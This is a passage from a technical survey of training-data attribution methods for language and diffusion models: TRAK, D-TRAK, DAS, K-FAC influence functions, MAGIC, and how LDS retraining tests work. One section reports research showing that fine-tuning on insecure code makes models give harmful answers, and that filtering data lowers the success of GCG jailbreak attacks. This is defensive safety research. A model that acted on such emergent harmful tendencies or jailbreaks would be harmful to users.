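*Under the Influence* tested whether the top-ranked texts contain the information a model needed. It trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or linked the two names in a fact. The attribution test kept only the questions the full model got right and the second model got wrong, so the removed sentences probably mattered.

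Removal often had a large effect on grammar. Accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54% at the largest scale. Accuracy on facts fell by only three or four percentage points, which left 52 usable facts for the model trained on general text and 261 for the one trained on Wikipedia.

The study compared three ways of handling curvature: none, TrackStar's mixed matrix without the optimizer correction, and K-FAC. All used unit-length gradients. With the best method for each case, the share of the top ten sentences that contained the removed pattern or fact was:

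| What the sentence had to contain | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There is" or "there are" with a quantifier | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, or words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns such as "himself" | 30% |
| Both names in a fact, general text | up to 35% |
| Both names in a fact, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC was best for grammar and TrackStar for facts, and the version without curvature was consistently the weakest. BM25 found sentences with the right reflexive pronoun every time, because it only has to match a word.

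Many of the other high-ranking sentences were relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" is partial evidence about which pronoun fits. In the Wikipedia test with K-FAC, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. The one-name sentences may be correct results, because removing the sentences with both names had little effect on accuracy. The model may have answered partly from general associations, as in the TrackStar results.

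Normalizing gradients to length one prevents long documents from dominating the results, but it can let very short ones dominate instead. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of them included one of the right names. In such a short text, a single name accounts for much of the gradient, so normalization gives that name a great deal of weight.

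### Tracing lost safety to fine-tuning data

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can connect texts with very different content. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with programming. They collected harmful answers from two such models and compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar but secure ones. An insecure program scored higher than a secure one in 60% of random pairs for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

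The models had trained on the insecure programs but not on the secure ones, so part of the difference could come from whether a program was in the training data. A model trained equally on both sets would be a useful control.

The filtering experiment mentioned earlier is more convincing. The dataset was Tulu 3, a popular collection for fine-tuning, and Reddy and colleagues trained four models on what remained. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to make the model comply with a harmful request:

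| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Without a random fifth | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Without the fifth that a language model rated least safe | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Without the fifth closest to unsafe answers | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Removing the examples closest to unsafe answers worked best for every model and mostly preserved scores on general benchmarks. The gradients came from a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the useful signal transferred to larger models and other model families. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, this method beat the language model's ratings by less than two percentage points.

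The scores evidently contain useful information, but what kind is unclear. Length alone does not explain them, because the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main parts of the dataset. Removed mathematics examples more often contained failed attempts to run code. Reddy and colleagues present such patterns only as suggestive, because they did not remove each kind of example separately.

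The method also gave some safe answers high scores. It removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, twice the overall rate, even though both datasets were made for safety training. One removed example was a short refusal of a request for illegal pornography. Its gradient may have resembled those of unsafe answers because the requests were about similar subjects.

Subtracting each example's similarity to safe answers to the same requests should reduce this effect of subject matter. Reddy and colleagues tested an earlier method that does this. Its attack success rates for the four models were 46.3%, 35.3%, 49.0% and 9.3%, all worse than those of their own method. The two methods also combine the unsafe examples differently, so the comparison does not show whether the subtraction caused the worse results.

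### Checking what a ranking reflects

Length is the easiest thing to check. If the top 100 texts are much longer or shorter than typical texts in the dataset, the rankings by cosine and by inner product are worth comparing. Setting a minimum text length removes most fragments, and splitting long documents into equal-sized passages removes much of the remaining difference in length.

Researchers can test how much the ranking depends on the answer's format by rewriting the target question so that the answer takes another form, such as a short sentence instead of a letter. Only the target's gradient needs recomputing, because the stored training gradients stay the same. If the new list of top-ranked training examples has almost nothing in common with the old one, the ranking depends mainly on format, and averaging the scores over several formats may help.

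A similar test for content keeps the prompt's wording and changes the fact. Texts that rank near the top for both "Carleton College is located in" and "Victoria Park is located in" probably match the template rather than the fact. BM25 is a useful comparison, and it is the better tool for someone who only needs a source that states the fact.

Researchers need to test whether the scores depend on each training example's label, meaning the answer it teaches. They can do this by replacing the answer in each of the twenty highest-scoring examples with its opposite (for example, a refusal with compliance, or a correct answer with a wrong one) and recomputing the gradients. The scores should change substantially. If they barely change, the ranking reflects the question or the format and is a poor guide to which answers to remove.

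Unlike these checks, the one-step test can show whether the texts affect the model. It takes little compute for a small number of texts, but it needs a fair comparison group. Random texts are too weak a comparison because they usually differ from the top-ranked texts in length and format, so the comparison texts should match the top-ranked ones in both.

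## Adapting the method to diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. To train one, a program takes an image $x$, picks a noise level $t$, usually between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon.$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so $x_1$ is almost the original image and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error, averaged over noise levels and noise samples:

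$$L(x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2.$$

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works back from the highest noise level to the lowest.

TRAK's margin has no counterpart in diffusion models, because there is no correct class or word. The network predicts an image, with 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture, and storing a gradient for each number is impractical. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) point out that one gradient per training image is enough, since an image affects training only through the gradient of its loss. They average that loss over many noise levels and samples, because a single random draw gives a very noisy gradient.

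The natural output to attribute for a target image is the probability that the model generates it. This probability is hard to compute and harder to differentiate, so *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* considers substitutes, including the training loss on the generated image and the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which adds up the same errors with a different weight for each noise level. Someone who tests the scores by retraining can compare these losses, or generate the image again from the same starting noise and see how much it changes.

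### D-TRAK

When the output is the training loss, the factor $-\ell'_i$ in TRAK's formula is −1 for every image. Dropping this constant sign and adding a ridge term gives

$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1} \phi_i, \qquad \phi(x) = P\, \nabla L(x, \hat\theta).$$

A high score now marks a training image that lowers the loss on the target.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, tried this score and then found by chance that the gradients of other functions worked better. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the squared length of the predicted noise:

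$$\phi(x) = P\, \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2.$$

The true noise no longer appears, so this function does not measure how well the model handles the image. D-TRAK nevertheless predicted the training loss after retraining better than TRAK did with gradients of that same loss. The table gives linear datamodeling scores (LDS) for generated images on CIFAR-2, here 5,000 photographs of cars and horses, with 100 noise levels and $k = 4{,}096$:

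| Function that supplies the gradients | LDS |
|---|---|
| Training loss (TRAK) | 0.121 |
| ELBO | 0.038 |
| Squared length of the predicted noise (D-TRAK) | 0.226 |
| Average entry of the predicted noise | 0.208 |
| Largest entry of the predicted noise | 0.081 |

The ELBO's poor result probably comes from how it weights the noise levels. With a common choice of variances, it weights the least noisy level about 50 times as heavily as the noisiest, so a few levels dominate the gradient.

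Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger photo sets, on faces (CelebA) and on paintings (ArtBench). For the paintings, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with LoRA adapters. They computed the scores from one model, with $k = 32{,}768$, and measured the LDS using models trained on 64 random halves of each dataset.

| Training set | Images | TRAK, 10 noise levels | TRAK, 100 levels | D-TRAK, 10 levels | D-TRAK, 100 levels |
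|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.159 | 0.188 | 0.257 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.022 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| CelebA | 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.215 |
| ArtBench-2 | 5,000 | 0.078 | 0.200 | 0.242 | 0.265 |
| ArtBench-5 | 12,500 | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.239 |

D-TRAK with 10 noise levels beat TRAK with 100 in every row, using a tenth of the gradient computations.

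These figures overstate how well both methods perform, because Zheng and colleagues tried ridge terms from 0.01 to 5 million and kept the one with the best LDS. They also chose D-TRAK's function by its LDS. A removal test gives more independent support. They removed the 1,000 highest-scoring images for each target, retrained, and generated the image again from the same starting noise. On CIFAR-2, the median distance between the old and new pictures was 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK. The content of the pictures also changed more with D-TRAK, with a median CLIP similarity of 0.881, compared with 0.943 for TRAK. D-TRAK had the larger effect on faces and paintings too.

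### Why an unjustified function does better

Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the parameters. The two gradients are

$$\nabla L = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top (\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top \epsilon_\theta\big].$$

The TRAK and D-TRAK gradients differ only in the vector that multiplies $J^\top$. TRAK uses the prediction error, which is small in a well-trained network, and D-TRAK uses the prediction itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest that D-TRAK's version preserves more of the information in $J$. They tested mixtures of the form $\eta\, \epsilon_\theta - (1-\eta)\, \epsilon$, where $\eta = 0.5$ gives TRAK and $\eta = 1$ gives D-TRAK. The LDS was lowest for TRAK and rose towards both $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, which uses only the true noise.

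Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation in *Diffusion Attribution Score*. They argue that the loss compares the model with the data, whereas attribution should compare the original model with the retrained one. They think the squared length works because it removes the data from the comparison. The result at $\eta = 0$ is hard to reconcile with this, since those gradients contain the true noise. D-TRAK's scores also fail to predict the squared length itself. When Zheng and colleagues measured it after retraining, D-TRAK's LDS was 0.0015, compared with 0.226 when they measured the training loss.

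The curvature matrix offers a more promising explanation. The Gauss–Newton matrix for the diffusion loss is

$$G = 2\, \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top J\big],$$

which does not contain the true noise at all. A standard way to estimate $J^\top J$ is to draw a random vector $u$ with independent standard normal entries and average $J^\top u\, u^\top J$. The true noise is such a vector, and a good network's prediction is close to it. At both ends of the mixture, then, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ may resemble the Gauss–Newton matrix more than it does in TRAK, where small and uneven prediction errors take the place of $u$.

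This account is incomplete because the true noise also determines $x_t$ and is therefore not independent of $J$, and because D-TRAK averages each image's gradients before taking outer products. Changing the function also changes the gradients on both sides of the matrix, which in theory should be gradients of the loss. An experiment that changed only the matrix and kept the loss gradients on both sides would separate the two effects.

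### Better curvature with the ordinary loss

*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* keeps the loss gradients but improves the estimate of $G$ by using eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, which needs no random projection. With the loss as the output, this method had a higher LDS than TRAK and D-TRAK in every setting tested, even with their ridge terms tuned for the best LDS. On CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, removing the images it ranked highest also raised the loss on the target more than removing those ranked highest by TRAK or D-TRAK.

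These results support the curvature explanation, but in an ablation within K-FAC, replacing the Gauss–Newton matrix with the empirical Fisher lowered the LDS only slightly. K-FAC may already fix another problem with TRAK's matrix, its low rank. TRAK has one averaged gradient per image, so 5,000 images give a matrix of rank at most 5,000, although $k$ is 32,768. The K-FAC version takes outer products for each noise sample before averaging, which captures many more directions.

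The low rank also explains why the ridge term matters so much here. TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely when this term was too small, while nearly any sufficiently small value worked for K-FAC. A smaller projection noticeably lowered the best LDS that TRAK and D-TRAK could reach, so it did not solve the problem.

The better matrix takes more computation. For CIFAR-10 with 200 targets and 250 noise samples per image, K-FAC took about 41 hours on an A100 graphics processor, including 35 hours to build the matrix. TRAK took about 15 hours.

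TRAK's default of storing numbers in 16 bits badly degraded its scores on diffusion models, so the study recommends 32 bits. Rounding K-FAC's target gradients to 8 bits barely changed the rankings. Low-rank compression worked much worse, because each gradient averages many passes with different noise. Storing a single pair of vectors per layer, as LoRIF does, is therefore risky for diffusion models.

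### Comparing the two models' predictions

Lin and colleagues' Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) replaces the change in loss with the change in the predicted noise:

$$\tau_i(z) \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \|\epsilon_{\hat\theta}(z_t, t) - \epsilon_{\hat\theta_{-i}}(z_t, t)\|^2.$$

A case with two pixels shows the difference. Suppose the true noise is $(1, 1)$, the original model predicts $(1, 0)$ and the retrained model predicts $(0, 1)$. Both predictions have a loss of 1, so the change in loss is zero, while DAS gives 2. (Both predictions also have a squared length of 1, so D-TRAK's function would miss the change as well.)

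To avoid retraining, DAS linearizes the predicted noise and takes one Newton step, as TRAK does for the margin. At a given noise level the result is

$$\tau_i(z) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \left\| \frac{g(z)^\top (G_t^\top G_t)^{-1} g_i\, r_i}{1 - h_i} \right\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the predicted noise, $G_t$ stacks these gradients for all training images, $r_i$ is the prediction error on image $i$ and $h_i$ is its leverage. In practice Lin and colleagues average over noise levels first, so that they need to invert only one matrix.

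On the same benchmarks, with 100 noise levels, DAS reached an LDS of 0.307 on CIFAR-2, 0.237 on CIFAR-10, 0.323 on ArtBench-2 and 0.328 on ArtBench-5, which is 0.05 to 0.09 higher than D-TRAK. Neither the DAS study nor the K-FAC study includes the other's method in its main experiments, so it is unclear which is better.

Lin and colleagues also tested the premise directly. They removed 1,000 random images from CIFAR-2, retrained the model, and regenerated 60 images from the same starting noise. The size of the change in each image correlated at 0.485 with the change in predicted noise and at 0.257 with the change in loss. This favours predicted noise, but predicted noise accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and 60 pairs is a small sample.

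The DAS score is a squared distance, which is never negative, so it does not show whether a training image made the target more or less likely. Adding the scores of several images also does not generally give the effect of removing them together. For example, two removals that shift the prediction in opposite directions can cancel, but their scores still add.

### Explaining one step of generation

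Different parts of an image take shape at different stages. Georgiev and colleagues therefore explain single steps, using a method that later papers call Journey-TRAK. At step $t$ the program has a half-finished image $x_t$. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of where the process is heading:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

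The output to explain is the model's error when it denoises this estimate at the same noise level, summed over several noise samples $\epsilon_j$:

$$f_t = \sum_j \big\|\epsilon_j - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_j,\, t\big)\big\|^2.$$

The training gradients still come from the ordinary loss over all noise levels, so attributing a new diffusion step or target requires computing only a new target gradient.

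In one example, a CIFAR-10 model generated a horse. Georgiev and colleagues stopped at various steps, finished the image many times from each and counted how often a classifier labelled the result a horse. The share rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. The training images with the highest attribution scores began to show horses at around step 575. After step 500, the training images with the most negative scores showed horses too, perhaps because only details such as the horse's colour were still undecided. A negative score late in generation therefore does not mean that a training image made the main subject less likely to appear.

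Georgiev and colleagues tested the scores by training five models on each of 100 random halves of CIFAR-10 and of MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. Only TRAK's scores, averaged over up to 50 models, predicted the effects of retraining at every stage of generation. Raw pixel similarity did about as well at some stages on CIFAR-10, especially early ones. The researchers also removed the top-scoring images for step 400, retrained, and used the new model only from step 400 to step 300. This changed the distribution of finished images more than removing the images most similar by pixels or CLIP did.

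Masking the error outside a chosen region restricts the explanation to one part of the picture, which helps when several features form at once. Journey-TRAK was not designed to explain a whole image, and averaging its step scores for that purpose works less well. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-2, this average had an LDS of 0.122, below ordinary TRAK's 0.159.

### Which outputs retraining can predict

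The predicted effects can be seriously wrong even when the LDS is good. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* compared predicted and actual changes in the loss on generated images after removing half the training data. The actual loss almost always rose, but the influence functions predicted rises and falls about equally often. They also overestimated the size of the changes. The LDS doesn't detect the errors in direction because it depends only on ranks.

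As with D-TRAK, a substitute sometimes works better in the calculation than the quantity of interest. Gradients from high noise levels often predicted changes in the loss at lower levels as well as the lower level's own gradients did, and sometimes much better. The training loss also predicted changes in the ELBO better than the ELBO itself did.

Above a certain dataset size, diffusion models trained on separate sets of images assigned nearly the same probability to each generated image and produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. With that much data, attribution scores still rank the training images, but they may have almost no effect to predict, because replacing even the whole training set with similar data would hardly change the output.

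### Text-to-image and video models

Methods for large models increasingly avoid computing gradients for each new question. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) train an embedding to reproduce the results of a slow method based on unlearning. Searching the embeddings then finds influential images in a few seconds, 2,500 to 400,000 times faster than earlier methods. On Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION, a very large web dataset, the method matched or exceeded the accuracy of existing ones.

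Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. Their teacher method, TID, combines gradients with Kronecker-factored curvature and needs no random projection. A second network, TIDE, learns to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations, so attributing a new image requires only a forward pass. As with Influcoder for text, errors in the teacher's rankings carry over to the student.

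*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) notes that earlier attribution methods for diffusion models deal with static appearance, so the training clips they rank highest may share a target video's scenery but not its motion.

The loss is also a poor output for questions about quality, because it does not track measures such as aesthetics or diversity. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) uses such measures to divide credit among artists or brands. It relies on the Shapley value, the average change in the measure when a contributor joins a random group of others. Retraining for every group would take far too long, so the method generates images from the existing model using only that group's prompts. In tests that included Stable Diffusion and the newer FLUX.1, it identified important contributors better than existing methods. However, it assumes that removing one artist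 barely changes the images for other artists' prompts, so it gives no credit for what one artist's work taught the model about another's style.

### Choices for a generated image

1. Decide what the explanation is about. The training loss suits a whole image, a single step or masked region suits one feature, and a measure such as aesthetics calls for a method like SurrogateSHAP.
2. Choose the retraining test before computing scores. Generating again from the same starting noise is closer to what most people mean by influence than a change in loss.
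3. Choose the method. K-FAC with the ordinary loss is the safest choice if there is time to build the matrix and no benchmark for tuning the ridge term. D-TRAK takes less computation but needs a tuned ridge term, a large $k$ and 32-bit numbers. DAS suits questions about how much the output would change, in whatever direction.
4. Spread the gradient computations over many noise levels. With 100 computations per image on CIFAR-2, D-TRAK's LDS was 0.260 for 100 levels with one noise sample each and 0.221 for 10 levels with ten samples each.
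5. Add more models last. Going from one model to eight raised D-TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 only from 0.249 to 0.278, a much smaller gain than averaging brings for classifiers.

Some faults can be detected without retraining. If new noise samples change the list of top images, the average needs more noise levels. If scores computed separately from the low and high noise levels do not broadly agree, the ranking depends on how the average weights the levels. Lin and colleagues improved both DAS and D-TRAK by rescaling the gradients from each noise level before averaging, which keeps a few levels from dominating.

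Gradient length is also easy to check. If the same few images rank near the top for unrelated targets and have unusually long gradients, their scores probably reflect length more than content. High-contrast images are particularly suspect, since Zheng and colleagues found that they had the largest scores for themselves on CIFAR-2. Dividing by gradient length is a useful comparison, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem. It greatly improved the rankings for language models, but on CIFAR-2 it lowered TRAK's LDS from 0.159 to 0.147.

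## Testing the scores against retraining

The quick diagnostics can expose bad scores, but showing that scores are good requires retraining the model on altered data and comparing the result with the prediction. Researchers either retrain on many random subsets and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), or remove a target's highest-scoring examples, retrain, and measure how far the model's output on that target falls.

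### The LDS protocol

Park and colleagues ran the test as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with half of the training examples.
2. Train five models on each subset with different random seeds, 500 models in all.
3. For each target, record every model's output and average it over the five models that share a subset. This gives 100 actual outcomes.
4. Add up the target's attribution scores over the members of each subset. This gives 100 predictions.
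5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists.
6. Average the correlations over 2,000 targets drawn at random from the validation set.
7. For a confidence interval, redraw the 100 subsets with replacement many times, recompute the average each time and keep the middle 95% of the results.

The last step redraws subsets instead of targets because the same 500 models are used for all 2,000 targets, so an unlucky draw of subsets affects every correlation at once. With 100 subsets, the correlation for a single target has a standard error of about 0.1. Averaging over targets reduces only the part of that error that differs from target to target.

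Testing the scores by retraining can take longer than computing them. By Park and colleagues' timings on one A100 graphics processor, 500 CIFAR-10 models take about four hours to train and 500 ImageNet models take about six days. Computing TRAK scores for ImageNet with 100 models took two days.

### How training noise caps the score

Two models trained on the same subset give different outputs, and no attribution method can predict that difference. Let $D$ be the variance between subsets that is due to the data, and $s^2$ the variance between seeds on the same subset. With $R$ models per subset, even a perfect method can reach a correlation of only

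$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{D + s^2/R}}.$$

This ceiling is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for ranks. If $s^2$ is four times $D$, the ceiling is 0.45 with one model per subset, 0.75 with five and 0.91 with twenty. The same scores would therefore get a much higher LDS in a test that trains more models per subset. Park and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-2, where TRAK's LDS was lower with one model per subset than with five. Khaddaj and colleagues give training randomness as one reason their LDS on ImageNet peaked at about 0.21.

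The share of data removed also changes the ceiling. If effects add up, the variance due to the data is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share removed, so it is about 25 times smaller for $q = 0.01$ than for $q = 0.5$. In the example above, removing only 1% would lower the five-model ceiling from 0.75 to 0.22. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by fixing the seed and the data order, which raises the ceiling to 1.

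Estimating the ceiling requires training two models on each subset. Let $r$ be the correlation, across subsets, between the outputs of the first and second models. The ceiling with $R$ models per subset is about $\sqrt{Rr/(1 + (R-1)r)}$, so $r = 0.2$ gives the ceilings in the example, 0.45 for $R = 1$ and 0.75 for $R = 5$. An LDS of 0.3 under a ceiling of 0.45 is a better result than an LDS of 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.9.

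The LDS also depends on how the model is trained. For QNLI, Park and colleagues trained BERT with plain gradient descent instead of its usual optimizer and removed a non-linear function before the last layer, which kept the outputs from saturating and raised the LDS. Wang and colleagues found that changing only a setting of the attribution method, the ridge term, could triple the score. LDS values are therefore comparable only within a study, even when another study uses the same dataset and architecture.

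### TRAK's results in 2023

Each cell gives the LDS, with the number of trained models and the total computing time in brackets.

| | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5; 3 min) | 0.162 (1,000; 500 min) | 0.056 (100; 100 min) | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20; 20 min) | 0.199 (5,000; 2,500 min) | 0.056 (20; 60 min) | 0.037 (1; 20,000 min) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10; 640 min) | 0.344 (20,000; 176,000 min) | 0.077 (1; 284 min) | 0.114 (1; 18,000 min) |
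| ImageNet | 0.188 (100; 2,920 min) | 0.145 (30,000; 525,000 min) | 0.008 (1; 76 min) | 0.037 (20; over 100,000 min) |

Park and colleagues report that TRAK is about as accurate as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. In the table, TRAK took between 125 and 275 times less computing time and used 200 to 2,000 times fewer models. These ratios compare TRAK with datamodels fitted on so few models that they scored slightly below TRAK. Datamodels score higher than TRAK when fitted on enough models, but that can mean training 300,000 networks on subsets of the data, which is hard to do in practice.

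The influence functions in the table were a weak baseline. Park and colleagues could apply Koh and Liang's iterative method only to the last layer, because with more layers it diverged or ran out of memory. The low scores are therefore little evidence of how well influence functions would perform with the whole network and an accurately computed inverse.

TRAK's individual scores agree only loosely with those of datamodels. On CIFAR-10, among training images with a nonzero datamodel score, the rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models and 0.19 with 20. For TracIn and influence functions it was between 0.00 and 0.03. Agreement between scores also matters for the LDS. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* proves that when two methods both predict by adding up scores, the ordinary correlation between their predictions for random subsets equals the correlation between their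 two lists of scores. The LDS therefore tests the whole list, and thousands of small scores can together affect it as much as the few large ones that people usually inspect.

### More accurate influence functions

By 2025, TRAK was no longer the most accurate method in its class. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* compared it with TracIn and several kinds of influence function, using 100 targets and 100 subsets of half the training data, with several retraining seeds per subset. The tasks ranged from small regression problems to CIFAR-10 and a fine-tuned GPT-2. The GPT-2 test, which left out TRAK, alone required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

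The paper's own method, ASTRA, improves on influence functions with EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature. It finds the product of the inverse curvature matrix and the target's gradient by repeating the update

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\, C\, \big[(G + \lambda I)\, v - \nabla f(z)\big].$$

The updates stop changing $v$ when $(G + \lambda I)\,v = \nabla f(z)$, at which point $v$ is the required product. If $C$ is the identity matrix, this is essentially Koh and Liang's procedure, which can take thousands of steps because it moves slowly along directions of low curvature. Stopping after $J$ steps has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the ridge term. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 200 steps, that adds 0.5, which removes most of the information in the low-curvature directions. ASTRA uses EK-FAC's approximate inverse as $C$ and starts from EK-FAC's answer. It usually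 converged within 200 steps.

ASTRA's influence functions reached an LDS of about 0.5 with one model in many settings, and often 0.6 when averaged over several models. They beat TRAK and TracIn in these tests, and EK-FAC in most settings. The gain was largest for the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the averaged LDS was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers. ASTRA needs extra steps for every target, but they add little computation to that of computing gradients for the whole training set.

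SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with another weakness of influence functions, the assumption that training has reached a minimum. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each. Along a direction with curvature $\mu$, an influence function multiplies the training gradient by $1/\mu$. For a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, SOURCE multiplies it by

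$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \mu}}{\mu}.$$

If $\eta K = 100$, both methods give a steep direction with $\mu = 1$ a factor of 1. For a flat direction with $\mu = 0.001$, the influence function's factor is 1,000 and SOURCE's is 95, because training did not last long enough to move the parameters further. The length of training thus replaces a hand-picked ridge term. SOURCE needs checkpoints and a curvature estimate for every segment, so it takes several times as much compute as EK-FAC at the end of training. *Better Training Data Attribution* also applied ASTRA's iterations to SOURCE, which again improved results in most settings.

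### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC method computes the exact influence function for one training run. It scored near-perfectly on CIFAR-10 and reached an LDS of 0.97 when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, with a random 1% of the instruction data removed. The existing methods they tested did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same axes.

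Four published tests used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, which makes the differences between protocols easy to see:

| Test | Share removed | Randomness | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 50% | averaged over five seeds | TracIn 0.056, TRAK 0.271 |
| *Better Training Data Attribution* | 50% | averaged over several seeds | EK-FAC 0.25, ASTRA 0.6 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | fixed | existing methods 0.25, MAGIC 0.96 |
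| *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* | 1% | fixed | MAGIC 0.91 |
| *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* | 5% | fixed | MAGIC 0.78 |

ASTRA's score of 0.6 and MAGIC's 0.96 are not enough to tell which method is better, because MAGIC was tested without seed noise and on a much smaller change to the training data. MAGIC's score fell by 0.13 when the share of data removed rose from 1% to 5%, but on a fine-tuned language model its LDS was above 0.99 at both shares.

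MAGIC's computing time compares well with that of the other methods only when there are few targets. It needs about 15 minutes for one CIFAR-10 image, so 1,000 targets would take around 250 hours, while TRAK, EK-FAC and ASTRA do most of their computation once for all targets. For many targets, ASTRA has the strongest results under the half-size protocol, and TRAK's remaining advantage is that it needs only projected gradients and one small matrix per model.

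MAGIC can also fail on long runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. Over a run of 30,518 steps, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. That compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, beyond the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Clipping the gradient made the scores finite but not accurate. Their LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, both indistinguishable from zero with only 12 subsets.

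MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. The tests used four 100-step windows from different stages of a larger model's training, with 48 retraining subsets per window. MAGIC's median LDS over eight targets ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the windows. Plain inner products of gradients scored close to zero on the same subsets.

Even these accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns across kinds of data did recur. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were two to three times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the corpus, and equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. When the researchers removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved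 none of 200 held-out problems. It solved 126 when they removed the arithmetic facts and 148 when they removed data at random. A kind of data can therefore have many extreme scores without being essential to the skill.

### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Someone who uses only the highest-ranked training examples may prefer to test just those. Park and colleagues did this for CLIP models trained on the captioned photographs of MS COCO. For each of 100 target image-caption pairs, they removed the highest-scoring training pairs, retrained ten times from scratch and measured the similarity the retrained models assigned to the target's image and caption. They divided this similarity by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles across the dataset.

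Removing the 400 pairs that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered this similarity by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs ranked highest by TracIn had no significant effect. TRAK's scores evidently measure something other than resemblance. For a picture of giraffes whose caption did not mention giraffes, TRAK's top training pairs shared the phrase "a couple of animals" and often showed other species.

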